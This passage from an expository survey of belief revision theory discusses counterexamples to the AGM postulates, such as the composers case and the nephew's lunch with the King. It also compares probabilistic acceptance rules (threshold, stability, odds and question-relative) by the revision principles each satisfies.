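- Selective revision lets the agent accept part of what she hears. A function f turns p into a sentence f(p), normally a consequence of p, and the result is K∗f(p).

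If a boy tells Ann that he had lunch at school with the King, selective revision allows her to believe that he had lunch at school without believing that the King was there. Semi-revision that adds the new sentence and then restores consistency needs a belief base, because a logically closed set that becomes inconsistent contains every sentence, so the old beliefs can't be recovered from it.

Screened revision cannot reproduce Ann's change of mind. If one of her core beliefs is that five-year-olds do not have lunch with kings, she rejects the boy's claim, but she must keep rejecting it after she hears about the school visit, because core beliefs survive every revision. If none of her core beliefs conflicts with the claim, she believes him at once.

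Credibility-limited revision is more flexible, since C could contain "he had lunch with the King, and the King visited his school" but not "he had lunch with the King". A common condition on C, that every consequence of a credible sentence is also credible, rules this out, but Booth and Varzinczak drop it. They rank worlds by ranges, as before, but allow a range to start at a higher number than it ends. Suppose Ann's ranges are as follows, where lower numbers mean more plausible worlds.

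| World | Range of ranks |
|---|---|
| No lunch with the King, no visit | 0 to 0 |
| No lunch with the King, visit | 1 to 1 |
| Lunch with the King, visit | 2 to 2 |
| Lunch with the King, no visit | 3 to 1 |

One world beats another if the second number of its range is lower than the first number of the other's. The last world beats itself because its second number, 1, is lower than its first, 3. Ann leaves open only the worlds that no remaining world beats.

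1. The boy tells her about the lunch, so only the last two worlds remain.
2. The last world beats both itself and the third world, so she has no world to leave open.
3. Since believing the boy would make her beliefs inconsistent, she rejects what he says.
4. If she had learned about the lunch and the visit together, only the third world would have remained. Nothing would have beaten it, and she would have believed both.

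### Has she already accepted it?

Defenders of Success can reply that Ann is no counterexample, because she had not decided to trust the boy's claim and so it was never an input. In *Belief revision and rational inference*, Freund and Lehmann (1994) list a similar idea among the assumptions of AGM, that if p contradicts K, the agent must have some good reason to prefer p to K. They add that this policy is obviously not right in every situation.

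The reply is fair, but it leaves out the most interesting part of the case, which is how Ann decided whether to believe the boy. She disbelieved him because of what she believed about kings and small children, and she changed her mind because she learned something else. Both steps are changes of belief in response to information, and AGM on this reading models neither. Non-prioritised models do include the decision, but mostly as a stipulation. In credibility-limited revision, Ann rejects the claim because it is not in C, and the theorist still has to explain why it isn't.

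Another defence changes the input to "my nephew says that he had lunch with the King". Ann can hardly refuse to believe that he said it. Whether she also believes what he said depends on how she ranks the worlds in which he says it. Suppose the order, from most to least plausible, is this:

1. He made it up, and the King did not visit.
2. The King visited, and the boy had lunch with him.
3. The King visited, but the boy made up the lunch.
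4. He had lunch with the King, although there was no visit.

When the boy speaks, Ann concludes that he made it up. If she also learns of the visit, she concludes that he is telling the truth. This is ordinary revision by a plausibility ordering, so it satisfies all eight postulates, including Success. It requires a language with sentences about who said what. The postulates don't determine whom Ann should trust, because they permit both a ranking on which she believes everything the boy says and one on which she believes nothing he says.

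### The three composers

The best-known objection to keeping compatible beliefs comes from Stalnaker (1994), in a paper on nonmonotonic consequence. With this kind of consequence, unlike Cn, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. One interpretation that Stalnaker considers is that q follows from p in this sense if an agent who revised her beliefs to accommodate p should accept q, which in AGM terms means that q is in K∗p. Subexpansion then corresponds to a principle that logicians call Rational Monotonicity:

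If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then K∗p ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q).

Given Closure and Success, this is equivalent to Subexpansion. K∗(p ∧ q) contains q, so if it contains all of K∗p, it also contains everything that follows from K∗p and q together, which is (K∗p)+q. Conversely, K∗p is part of (K∗p)+q, so if K∗(p ∧ q) contains (K∗p)+q, it also contains K∗p.

Strasser and Antonelli (2024), in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, retell the case, which goes back to an example W. V. Quine used to discuss counterfactual conditionals. Ann believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. We assume that each composer is either Italian or French. We write each possible world as three letters giving the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie in that order, so IIF is the world in which only Satie is French. At first, IFF is the only world compatible with Ann's beliefs. Let p be "Verdi and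 Bizet are compatriots" and q be "Verdi and Satie are compatriots".

1. Suppose she learns p. Either Verdi is French or Bizet is Italian, and she cannot tell which, so she gives up both beliefs. Since p has nothing to do with Satie, she still believes that he is French. She leaves open FFF and IIF.
2. In FFF, Verdi and Satie are compatriots. So ¬q is not in K∗p.
3. Suppose instead that she learns p ∧ q. All three are now compatriots, and she cannot tell whether they are French or Italian. She leaves open FFF and III, and no longer believes that Satie is French.
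4. "Satie is French" is in K∗p but not in K∗(p ∧ q), which violates Rational Monotonicity and therefore Subexpansion.

This version does not violate Preservation, because both p and p ∧ q contradict Ann's original beliefs. Lin changes the story so that Ann learns p first and then q. Before she learns q, she believes that Satie is French and considers FFF possible, so q is compatible with everything she believes. But when she learns q, she gives up her belief about Satie. This second revision violates Preservation, and therefore Vacuity.

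An agent who satisfied all eight postulates would conclude in both versions that all three composers are French. Freund and Lehmann prove that if ¬q is not in K∗p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗(p ∧ q), because both equal (K∗p)+q.

Freund and Lehmann thought that people who wanted to drop an AGM postulate mostly did so to make room for some other principle, not because they had a direct objection to the postulate. Stalnaker, however, objects to Preservation directly. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), which questions Preservation on probabilistic grounds, distinguishes it from the weaker principle that learning something compatible with one's beliefs should not lead one to reverse any of them. Ann respects this weaker principle, because she stops believing that Satie is French but does not come to believe that he is Italian.

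No plausibility ordering of the AGM kind can produce her beliefs. When she learns p, she leaves FFF and IIF open but not III, so the ordering must rank FFF and IIF equally and both above III. But when she learns p ∧ q, she leaves both FFF and III open, which requires them to rank equally.

Lin reproduces her beliefs with an ordering that does not rank every pair of worlds. One world is more plausible than another if the composers she was wrong about in the first are some but not all of those she was wrong about in the second. In IIF she was wrong about Bizet, and in III about Bizet and Satie, so IIF is more plausible than III. In FFF she was wrong only about Verdi, so the ordering does not compare it with either. Her reasoning is therefore coherent if a rational person may have no view on whether a mistake about Verdi is more plausible than mistakes about both Bizet and Satie.

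### Can the case be explained away?

Lin's version violates Preservation only if Ann still believes that Satie is French after learning p, has not ruled out q, and gives up that belief when she learns q. A defender of Preservation must deny one of these conditions or argue that Ann is irrational.

One way to do so is to add information that the story leaves out, such as how Ann formed her beliefs. Suppose she read about each composer in a separate book, and the books are equally reliable. If all three are French, one book is wrong, and if all three are Italian, two are. When she learns q, it seems reasonable for her to conclude that they are all French, so she keeps her belief about Satie. Suppose instead that she found Bizet and Satie on a single list of French composers. If Bizet is Italian, the list may well be unreliable, so p already gives her a reason to doubt that Satie is French,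 and she loses that belief before she learns q. Both versions fit an AGM plausibility ordering, and she violates no postulate in either.

These additions do not help if Ann has forgotten where she learned any of this. She might then treat all the remaining possibilities as equally plausible, but she would have to leave III open as soon as she learns p, so being told something about Verdi and Bizet would make her doubt that Satie is French. A defender of the postulates has to say either that she should do this or that she should somehow rank the possible mistakes. Rationality does not seem to require either.

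Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, examine another of Stalnaker's cases, which concerns repeated revision. Witnesses report on two coins in closed boxes, and a more reliable witness then contradicts an earlier report about one of them. Pacuit and colleagues show that what one should now believe about the other coin depends on whether the earlier reports were independent or tended to be right or wrong together, which the story does not specify. They construct a probabilistic model for each reading, and each can be turned into a model that satisfies the AGM postulates. They conclude that the example is too underdescribed to be a good counterexample. Much of this agrees with Stalnaker (2008), who argues in *Iterated Belief Revision* that one can say little of substance about repeated revision without representing information about one's sources.

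A different defence is that the story misdescribes the input. According to Lin, who credits Horacio Arló-Costa with the suggestion, Ann would have to learn in some particular way that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. She might hear it from her music teacher, or see both composers in red on a chart that colours composers by nationality, without knowing which nationality red stands for. The defender hopes that no realistic version of the story will violate Preservation.

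The chart example does not support this. Suppose Ann sees that Verdi and Bizet are both red, while a sheet of paper covers Satie's name. She still believes that Satie is French, but has no view on whether he is red too, since that depends on whether red stands for France. Then she removes the paper and sees that he is red. This is compatible with everything she believed, and it puts her in the same position as learning q did in the original story. So if she was right to doubt that Satie is French in that story, she is right to doubt it here too.

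Pacuit and colleagues also propose a general test for telling a counterexample from a misapplication, based on coarsening at random, a condition studied by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern. Roughly, an agent must be equally likely to receive a given piece of information in every world in which it is true. If the condition holds, she can revise by the information alone and ignore how it reached her. If it fails, one should describe the situation in more detail, including how the information arrives, before blaming the theory.

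Suppose, for example, that Ann learns p and q from a guide to Italian opera that mentions compatriots only when they are Italian. The condition fails because she is much more likely to read p if Verdi and Bizet are Italian than if they are French. In the fuller description, her first input is that the guide mentions Verdi and Bizet as compatriots. She concludes that both are Italian. When the guide adds Satie, this contradicts her belief that he is French. Preservation then no longer applies, so she may give up that belief without violating the postulate.

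The chart passes the test because it shows Verdi and Satie in the same colour whenever they are compatriots, whether French or Italian, so how she found out gives her no further clue. Pacuit and colleagues allow that there can be genuine counterexamples, including cases in which AGM gives a counterintuitive answer even though the description of the case is independently motivated. In such cases, any detail added just to save the postulate would be contrived. The chart looks like such a case for an agent who cannot compare the possible mistakes.

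A change of question may explain why Ann came to doubt her belief about Satie, but it does not show that she kept it. At first she asks what nationality Satie is, and after q she asks what nationality the three composers share, so one might say that her two answers need not agree. But an answer to the later question also answers the earlier one. If she now has no view on whether all three are French or all three are Italian, she no longer has a view on Satie's nationality.

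The composers example therefore remains a good objection to Vacuity and Subexpansion as requirements on every rational agent. Ann satisfies the other six postulates, so the example is not an objection to them. She also satisfies the two weaker principles that replace Vacuity and Subexpansion when some worlds are unranked.

The defence by redescription also raises a problem. If the input is never that a coin landed heads but only that a witness says so, one can ask why it isn't merely that the witness uttered certain words. Lin points out that on this strictest view, an agent would almost never receive contradictory inputs, since one person can utter "heads" and another "tails" without contradiction. A theory of how to respond to such inputs would then rarely apply. If the input can instead be that the coin landed heads, the theory covers conflicting testimony but omits the step from hearing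 a witness to believing what the witness said. AGM does not distinguish the two kinds of information, and Lin thinks it an open question which of them, or what combination, the theory should use.

### What a postulate could require

Whether a case refutes a postulate also depends on what the postulate is meant to require, and of whom. Lin distinguishes several readings of Preservation, and every other postulate can be read in the same ways. Suppose that when Zoe learns that it is Tuesday, she groundlessly switches to believing that there was no hen, although she remembers one. Whether this lapse counts against Preservation depends on the reading.

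| Reading of Preservation | Verdict on Zoe's lapse | What it leaves to explain |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is rational at a time only if she complies at that time. | She must go on believing that there is no hen. | Nothing, because the verdict is wrong. |
| An agent is perfectly rational only if she has never violated it and never would. | She is not perfectly rational, whatever she does now. | How perfect rationality bears on imperfect people. |
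| A strategy for revising beliefs is rational only if every revision it permits complies. | If she was following a strategy, it was irrational. | How the rationality of strategies bears on that of agents. |
| Other things being equal, an agent should comply. | She may have a good reason not to comply now. | When other things are equal, and what outweighs the rule. |

The lapse refutes the first reading of Preservation and of every other formal postulate. It stands in for a case that Lin calls "One's Embarrassing Past".

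Lin sees two ways to respond. One is to repair the first reading now, by adding conditions to Preservation until people like Zoe no longer violate it. Exempting everyone who thinks she has ever violated Preservation would exempt nearly everyone, so a better repair might exempt only beliefs that the agent traces to a violation. Zoe could then give up her belief that there is no hen and would have to keep the rest. But people often forget how they came by a belief, and someone who had forgotten the violation would have to keep the belief it led to. Lin expects that any condition strong enough to guide people and weak enough to avoid counterexamples will be complicated.

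The other response is to adopt one of the remaining readings and accept what Lin calls a debt, the obligation to explain later what that reading implies for ordinary agents. The usual choice is the reading about perfect rationality. It avoids the objection from Zoe's case but not the one from the composers, since nothing in Ann's story suggests that she has ever made a mistake in reasoning. The nephew's case also remains an objection to Success, because a perfectly rational aunt would be no more likely to believe him.

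The reading about strategies may be able to give Zoe some advice after she has departed from the strategy she should have followed. Lin defines a strategy as a function that assigns a belief set to every sequence of inputs, so its advice can depend on everything Zoe has learned and not only on what she now believes. Suppose a strategy that satisfies Preservation starts with the belief about the hen. After "the gate is green" and "it is Tuesday", it recommends believing both and keeping the belief about the hen. Zoe can return to the strategy by adopting these beliefs, because she remembers what she started with and what she has learned since. The strategy gives no advice to someone who has forgotten these things or who never had a strategy, and many different strategies may fit Zoe's initial beliefs.

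The last reading can accommodate both the composers and the lapse, because one can say that other things are not equal in either case. But unless someone specifies in advance which circumstances excuse an agent from keeping her compatible beliefs, a defender can meet any counterexample by adding it to the list of excuses. Lin suggests that specifying these circumstances would require a logic for reasoning about obligations that have exceptions. Such a logic would have to explain why forgetting where she read about Satie might excuse Ann, but being tired of believing in the hen would not excuse Zoe.

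## Deriving beliefs from probabilities

The composers case tests a postulate against a judgement about one story. Another test starts from an agent's credences. If these determine what she believes, and she updates them by Bayes' rule, we can calculate what she will believe after learning p and compare the result with the postulates.

Her credence in q, written P(q), is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which q is true. Her credence in q given p is

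P(q | p) = P(p ∧ q) / P(p).

According to Bayes' rule, when Ann learns p, her new credence in q is her earlier conditional probability of q given p. Her bus was late in 96 of her 100 equally likely worlds, and it also rained in 94 of those 96. If she learns that the bus was late, her credence in rain rises from 0.96 to 94/96, or about 0.98. She discards the worlds where the bus was on time and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

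An acceptance rule specifies which sentences an agent believes, given her credences. K is the set of sentences the rule yields now, and K∗p is the set it yields after she updates on p. Success and Extensionality hold under any sensible rule, because P(p | p) = 1 and equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. Whether most of the other postulates hold depends on the rule.

### Belief as certainty

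Suppose she believes exactly the sentences with probability 1. Her beliefs are then closed, and for any p with a probability above 0, revision is the same as expansion:

1. She believes q after learning p if and only if P(p ∧ ¬q) = 0.
2. Since p → q is false exactly when p ∧ ¬q is true, this means that P(p → q) = 1.
3. So she believes q after learning p if and only if p → q is in K, which means that q is in K+p.

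Inclusion and Preservation therefore hold, but only because Ann can never give up a belief. If P(q) = 1, then P(q | p) = 1 for every p that she can learn. She cannot learn ¬q, because P(¬q) = 0 and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. If she assigns probability 1 to the bird in the trap being white, she has no way to respond when she sees that it is black.

Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls this the accumulation problem. Reserving probability 1 for logical and analytic truths, as Richard Jeffrey recommended, would avoid it. Hansson thinks this gives up too much, because reasoning from full beliefs takes much less work than reasoning with probabilities, and both science and everyday life take for granted many claims that could turn out to be false.

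### Beliefs an infinitesimal short of certainty

Hansson's solution uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. An agent believes a sentence if its probability is 1 or infinitesimally less. The sentence's negation can then have a probability above 0, so she can learn that she was wrong.

Ann's first ranking of the worlds in the swan example shows how this works. Let ε be an infinitesimal. The worlds of rank 1 have a total probability of ε, those of rank 2 have ε², those of rank 3 have ε³, and the white European swan has the rest. Worlds of the same rank are equally probable. When Ann sees that the bird is not white, four worlds remain.

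| World (the bird is not white) | Probability before the update |
|---|---|
| a swan from outside Europe | ε/2 |
| a European bird that is not a swan | ε²/2 |
| a European swan | ε³/3 |
| neither European nor a swan | ε³/3 |

The first world is infinitely more probable than the other three together, so after the update its probability is infinitesimally close to 1. Ann believes that the bird is a swan from outside Europe, just as she did when she revised by the ranking.

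Hansson proves that the match is general. If the belief set is consistent, the language has finitely many atomic sentences, and only contradictions have probability 0, then the revisions that such credences generate are exactly the AGM revisions, except when the input is a contradiction. An AGM agent believes everything when given a contradiction, whereas Hansson's agent ignores it, which seems wiser. Pacuit and colleagues had already proved a similar correspondence.

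Hansson also changes Bayes' rule slightly. An agent who learns p keeps an infinitesimal share δ for the possibility that p is false, and her new credence in q is

(1 − δ) × P(q | p) + δ × P(q | ¬p).

This makes no difference to her beliefs after one revision, but it allows her to change her mind about p later.

Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) show in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* that all the AGM postulates also hold for full conditional probabilities, without infinitesimals. Full conditional probabilities assign a credence to q given p even when p has probability 0. But if an agent has ranges of credences instead of exact ones, the two postulates that equate revision with expansion can fail, because learning something can make her credences less precise. Suppose Ann has credence 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads, and has no idea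 how a second coin is biased. If she learns that both landed the same way up, her credence that the first landed heads should now equal the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

Hansson suggests only that the model has the right structure, not that people have infinitesimal credences. The infinitesimals play the same role as the plausibility ranking, so they do not explain why Ann should prefer a foreign swan to a European duck. The model also covers only beliefs of which she is all but certain, so it leaves out her belief that it will rain, which has a credence of 0.96.

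### A fixed threshold

The threshold rule does count Ann's belief about the rain, though at the price of closure under conjunction. To see what else it gives up, it helps to break up the AGM account of unsurprising news into smaller claims. Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow, in *Belief Revision from Probability*, study five principles, all of which AGM agents satisfy. One is Preservation. Another is the weaker principle of no reversal, by which learning something compatible with her beliefs never leads her to believe the negation of one of them. The other three concern old news:

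- No gain from old news: learning what she already believes gives her no new beliefs.
- No loss from old news: learning what she already believes costs her none of her beliefs.
- No reversal from old news: learning what she already believes never leads her to believe the negation of one of her beliefs.

Only the last of the five holds under a fixed threshold, and only if the threshold is high enough. Suppose that the threshold is 0.95. In 90 of Ann's 100 worlds it rains and the bus is late, in five it only rains, and in five the bus is only late. She believes that it will rain and that the bus will be late, each with a credence of 0.95. When she learns that the bus is late, as she already believed, her credence in rain drops to 90/95, or about 0.947, so she no longer believes that it will rain.

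Expected news can reverse an agent's belief only if the probability threshold for belief is low. Let the threshold be t, and suppose she believes both p and q and then learns p.

1. Since P(q) ≥ t, P(¬q) ≤ 1 − t, and so P(p ∧ ¬q) ≤ 1 − t.
2. Since P(p) ≥ t, P(¬q | p) ≤ (1 − t)/t.
3. To believe ¬q, she needs P(¬q | p) ≥ t, which is possible only if t ≤ (1 − t)/t, that is, t² + t ≤ 1.
4. So t can be at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

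If an agent believes every proposition in which her credence is at least 0.6, learning something she already believes can reverse another of her beliefs. Suppose her credence is 0.4 in p ∧ ¬q, 0.2 in p ∧ q and 0.4 in ¬p ∧ q. She believes both p and q, since her credence in each is 0.6. After she learns p, her credence in ¬q rises to 2/3, so she now believes ¬q.

For some credences and thresholds, threshold beliefs are deductively closed. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) assume that every world has nonzero probability and that the threshold is above 1/2. They show that an agent's beliefs are then closed exactly when she has a belief that is no more probable than any other, and each world in which it is true is more probable than all the worlds in which it is false combined. That belief then entails all her others.

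The condition is demanding. Suppose her strongest belief is true in n worlds, and let r be the total probability of the other worlds. Each of the n worlds has a probability above r, so 1 > nr + r, which means that r is less than 1/(n + 1). Her strongest belief therefore has a probability above n/(n + 1). This is 1/2 when n is 1 and 0.99 when n is 99.

### Leitgeb's stability rule

Hannes Leitgeb bases a theory of belief on a condition of this kind. Mierzewski's *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains the strict form of the rule. Given a threshold t of at least 1/2, a set of worlds is stable if its probability stays above t whenever the agent learns something compatible with the set. Of any two stable sets, one contains the other, so there is a smallest one, and the agent leaves open exactly the worlds in it.

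To test a set S for stability, one need only consider the worst news for each of its worlds w, which is that the actual world is either w or somewhere outside S. So S is stable if and only if, for every w in S,

P(w) > t/(1 − t) × P(outside S).

When t is 1/2, each open world must be more probable than all the excluded worlds together, as in the result about closed threshold beliefs.

The rule satisfies Preservation. Suppose that S is the smallest stable set and the agent learns p, which is compatible with S. Let S′ contain the worlds of S in which p is true. If she then learns any q compatible with S′, p and q together are compatible with S, so the probability of S is still above t. S′ has the same probability, because she has learned p. So S′ is stable for her new credences, and the smallest set stable for those credences is S′ or a subset of it. Every world in that set was already in S,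 so she loses no beliefs.

But she can gain beliefs that, by AGM's standards, she should not have. In an example adapted from Mierzewski, Zoe's hen has escaped, and Zoe has credence 0.4 that it is in the barn, 0.35 that it is in the orchard and 0.25 that it is in the lane. Let t be 1/2.

1. The barn alone is not stable, because 0.4 is less than 0.35 + 0.25.
2. The barn and the orchard together are stable, because each is more probable than the lane. So Zoe believes that the hen is not in the lane.
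3. Tom looks in the lane and tells her that it is not there. Her credence in the barn becomes 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53.
4. The barn alone is now stable, so she believes that the hen is in the barn.

Tom told her only what she already believed, but she now has a new belief that does not follow from her old ones. This violates Inclusion and the principle of no gain from old news.

Grove's construction can avoid this. The stable sets are nested, so they can serve as spheres, and revision by these spheres satisfies all eight postulates. Zoe would then still leave both the barn and the orchard open after Tom's report. But the rule gives different beliefs for her new credences. In his later work, Leitgeb therefore requires only that her open worlds form a stable set, not necessarily the smallest one, so both responses to Tom are acceptable.

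This makes AGM revision compatible with Bayes' rule, but only if the credence needed for belief can shift. Suppose that Zoe's credence that a hen is in the barn is 0.55, and that her credence is 0.15 for each of three other places, including the orchard and the lane. She believes that the hen is in the barn. If she learns that it is not, revision by spheres leaves all three other places open, so she does not believe that it is in the orchard or the lane. Yet her credence that it is in one of those two places is now 2/3, and 0.55 was enough for belief before. Mierzewski finds it unclear why such a shift would be rational unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

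### Patterns of reasoning that stability keeps and loses

Without that change, the stability rule also fails a principle often called Or, under which an agent who would believe r on learning p, and also on learning q, would believe r on learning p ∨ q. In Mierzewski's example, someone draws a ball from an urn with four red, three green and three blue balls, and t is again 1/2.

- If Ann learns that the ball is green, she believes that it is not blue.
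- If she learns that it is not green, her credence in red becomes 4/7, so she believes that it is red and therefore not blue.
- For now, no colour is more probable than the other two together, and no pair of colours is stable either. She has no view on whether the ball is blue.

Ann knows that she will believe the ball is not blue whatever she learns about whether it is green, but she does not believe it yet. Mierzewski suggests, without taking sides, that how odd this is may depend on how one reads such conditional beliefs. It is odd if they are commitments that Ann already knowingly has, but less so if they only describe what would happen to her beliefs if she actually learned something.

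The rule also fails Cut, which says that if someone would believe q on learning p, and r on learning both p and q, they would believe r on learning p alone. Zoe's hen is a counterexample when p is a tautology, q is "it is not in the lane" and r is "it is in the barn". The rule does satisfy closure under conjunction and Rational Monotonicity, the principle that Stalnaker's composers example was meant to refute. This combination is unusual because logics with Rational Monotonicity normally have Or as well.

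Mierzewski's main result describes exactly which revisions the stability rule can produce. Plausibility orderings cannot describe them, because an ordering with the barn and the orchard at the top keeps both there when Zoe rules out the lane. Mierzewski instead uses a function that assigns to each proposition p the worlds the agent would leave open on learning p. The theorem gives conditions that such a function meets if and only if some credences generate it by the stability rule.

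One of these conditions corresponds to Rational Monotonicity. Another, which is simplest when t is 1/2, concerns comparisons. If Zoe would conclude "barn" on learning that the hen is in the barn or the orchard, she must find the barn more probable than the orchard. If the left side of every comparison in a list is at least as probable as the right, and every place occurs as often on the left as on the right, then the probabilities on the two sides add up to the same total, so no comparison in the list can be strict. For instance, she cannot find the barn more probable than the orchard, the orchard more probable than the lane and the lane more probable than the barn. Mierzewski points out that this condition encodes probabilities implicitly, although the conditions do not mention them.

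### A coin that lands tails

Goodman and Salow reject Preservation because of the following case. Someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and Ann believes something only if her credence in it is at least 0.99. Her credence that the coin will land heads within six flips is 63/64, or about 0.984, and her credence that it will do so within seven is 127/128, or about 0.992. So she believes that it will land heads within seven flips.

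The first flip lands tails. Her credence that heads will come up by the seventh flip falls to 0.984, since it must now come up within the next six. She gives up that belief and believes instead that heads will come up by the eighth. This violates Preservation, because the tail was compatible with everything she believed.

Goodman and Salow think she is right, and it is hard to see what else she should do. Suppose she kept the belief and the coin went on landing tails. Each tail up to the sixth would be compatible with heads on the seventh flip, so Preservation would require her to keep the belief each time. After six tails, she would believe that the next flip of a fair coin will land heads.

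An agent who follows the stability rule avoids this because she has no such belief to lose. The chance that the first head comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, the same as the chance that it comes later, so the last world she left open would never be more probable than the excluded worlds combined. With a biased coin, she believes that the first flip will land heads if the chance of heads is above t, and otherwise has no beliefs about how many flips there will be. If t is 0.9 and the chance of heads is 0.89, she does not even believe that heads will come within a hundred flips.

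A supporter of the rule can reply that the worlds are too fine-grained. If the only question is whether heads will come within seven flips, there are two worlds, with probabilities 127/128 and 1/128, and she believes that heads will come even with t at 0.99. But after one tail the odds are 63 to 1, and a threshold of 0.99 requires more than 99 to 1, so she gives up the belief. The coarser question therefore restores her initial belief, but the rule then violates Preservation.

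### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Lin and Kelly proved in 2012 that, under some plausible assumptions about acceptance rules, no such rule can yield AGM revision for an agent who updates by Bayes' rule. Mierzewski attributes this impossibility to a conflict between Or and Rational Monotonicity. The stability rule keeps Rational Monotonicity, while Lin and Kelly's own rule keeps Or. Hansson's model avoids the conflict by using hyperreal credences.

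Under their rule, an agent rules out a world exactly when some other world is more than q times as probable, where q is a fixed number of at least 1. Let q be 100 in the coin case. A first head on flip 1 is 64 times as probable as one on flip 7, so Ann leaves flip 7 open. For flip 8 the factor is 128, so she rules it out. She therefore believes heads will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, she then believes heads will come by the eighth.

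Updating by Bayes' rule preserves the probability ratios between the remaining worlds. One can therefore rank one world as more plausible than another when it is more than q times as probable, and revise beliefs by that ordering. The ordering is transitive but does not rank every pair of worlds, so it allows reasoning like Ann's about the composers. If q is 1.5, Zoe rules out the lane because the barn is 1.6 times as probable, but she leaves the barn and the orchard open. Tom's report then changes nothing, as AGM requires. Lin and Kelly showed that the logic of their rule is exactly System P, a standard nonmonotonic logic that includes Or and Cut but not Rational Monotonicity.

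Goodman and Salow consider the rule's main defect to be that it compares worlds only in pairs and ignores the total probability of what the agent believes. Suppose Ann has a deck of cards that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to be a trick deck of 52 Aces of Spades. If the question is which deck she has and which card she will draw, each card from the ordinary deck has a probability of 0.9/52, or about 0.017. The trick deck has a probability of 0.1, nearly six times as much. With q at 5, she believes that she has the trick deck, although her credence in this is only 0.1. With enough cards in the ordinary deck, she could believe this at any credence above zero.

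If the question is only which deck she has, the ordinary deck is nine times as probable and the problem disappears. But new information can then change the ratios between the answers. In another version, which goes back to Ian Hacking, the deck is ordinary with probability 1/5. Otherwise it is one of 52 equally likely trick decks, each of which repeats a single card. Let q be 3.

1. The ordinary deck is 13 times as probable as any particular trick deck, so Ann believes that she has the ordinary one.
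2. She draws a card, say the Queen of Hearts. The chance of having the ordinary deck and drawing this card was 1/260, and the chance of having the Queen of Hearts trick deck was 4/260.
3. She now believes that she has a trick deck, and she could have foreseen this whichever card she drew.

This cannot happen if every belief needs a credence above 1/2. Her present credence that the deck is ordinary is an average of the credences she might have after drawing a card. If all of those are below 1/2, so is her present credence.

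### Goodman and Salow's question-relative rule

Goodman and Salow want beliefs that are closed but never improbable. Their rule starts from a question, which divides the worlds into answers, and a threshold t. A world compatible with the agent's evidence is also compatible with her beliefs if and only if the answers more probable than its own have a total probability below t. She therefore includes answers from the most probable down until their total reaches t, along with any answers tied with the last one. Everything she believes then has a probability of at least t.

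For the coin, the question is how many flips there will be. The answers more probable than seven have a total probability of 63/64, which is below 0.99, so she does not rule out seven. The answers more probable than eight have a total probability of 127/128, so she rules out eight. As before, Preservation fails after one tail.

The rule also allows someone to gain new beliefs by learning something she already believed. Suppose Ann leaves before the first flip, and someone later tells her that heads came within seven flips, as she believed. Her credence that it came within six is now 126/127, or about 0.992, so she believes that too. Goodman and Salow find this unsurprising, because Ann had only inferred that heads would come within seven flips, and now that this is part of her evidence, she can infer more from it.

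The no-reversal principle can also fail. Ann again has the deck that is 90% likely to be ordinary, the question is whether it is ordinary, and t is 0.85.

1. Her credence that the deck is ordinary is 0.9, so she believes that it is. This leaves open that she will draw the Ace of Spades by chance.
2. She draws the Ace of Spades. The chance of drawing it from an ordinary deck was 0.9/52, or about 0.0173, and the chance of having the trick deck was 0.1.
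3. Her credence that she has the trick deck is now 0.1/0.1173, or about 0.852. This is just above the threshold, so she believes that the deck is a trick one.

What she learned was compatible with her beliefs, and yet it reversed one of them.

Whether the case is a counterexample depends on which question Ann asks. If she also asks whether she will draw the Ace of Spades, she initially believes, with a credence of about 0.883, that the deck is ordinary and that she will not draw the ace. Drawing it then contradicts her beliefs, so the principle does not apply. If she instead asks both which deck it is and which card she will draw, she leaves every world open and has no belief about the deck.

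Goodman and Salow prove that reversals of this kind cannot happen when the question is fine enough, meaning that new information changes the relative probability of two answers only by ruling one of them out. But fine questions often lead to scepticism. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, one can reasonably believe that there will not be more than 90 heads. Ann believes this if the question is how many heads there will be. But that question is not fine enough, since a tail on the first flip makes 49 heads more probable than 51. The natural question that is fine enough is which exact sequence will occur. All sequences are equally probable, so she would have no beliefs about the result.

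With coarser questions, an agent may even know that she is about to lose a belief. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die, t is 0.65, and Ann asks whether the result is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5, or 6. She believes that it is at most 4, with a credence of 2/3. Then she learns whether it is odd or even. If it is odd, then 1, 3 and 5 are equally probable, so she leaves 5 open and loses the belief. If it is even, she loses it in the same way because she leaves 6 open. A critic can fairly ask why she should hold a belief that she knows she will lose when she learns this.

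Goodman and Salow answer that the relevant question is usually the one under discussion when we say what someone believes. If we start to discuss a possible discovery, the question tends to become finer, which makes counterexamples hard to pin down. This seems right about how people talk, but it means that Ann's credences and evidence do not determine whether she believes the deck is ordinary. Her beliefs are also closed only relative to each question. In the lottery, she believes ticket 1 will lose if the question is whether it will win, but not if the question is which ticket will win. Her beliefs relative to different questions are like the fragments of Lewis's mind. The other two rules that yield closed beliefs from ordinary credences also depend on the question, since each gives different results when worlds are finer or coarser.

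### Which principles survive

The table compares the rules, assuming for the stability, odds and question-relative rules that the question is fine enough.

| | Fixed threshold | Stability | Odds | Question-relative | Hansson's near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| No reversal | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No gain from old news | no | no | yes | no | yes |
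| No loss from old news | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No reversal from old news | above about 0.618 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beliefs closed under consequence | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Every belief highly probable | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

With coarser questions, the odds and question-relative rules also lose the principle of no reversal, and the stability rule loses Preservation.

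### Is Preservation a norm?

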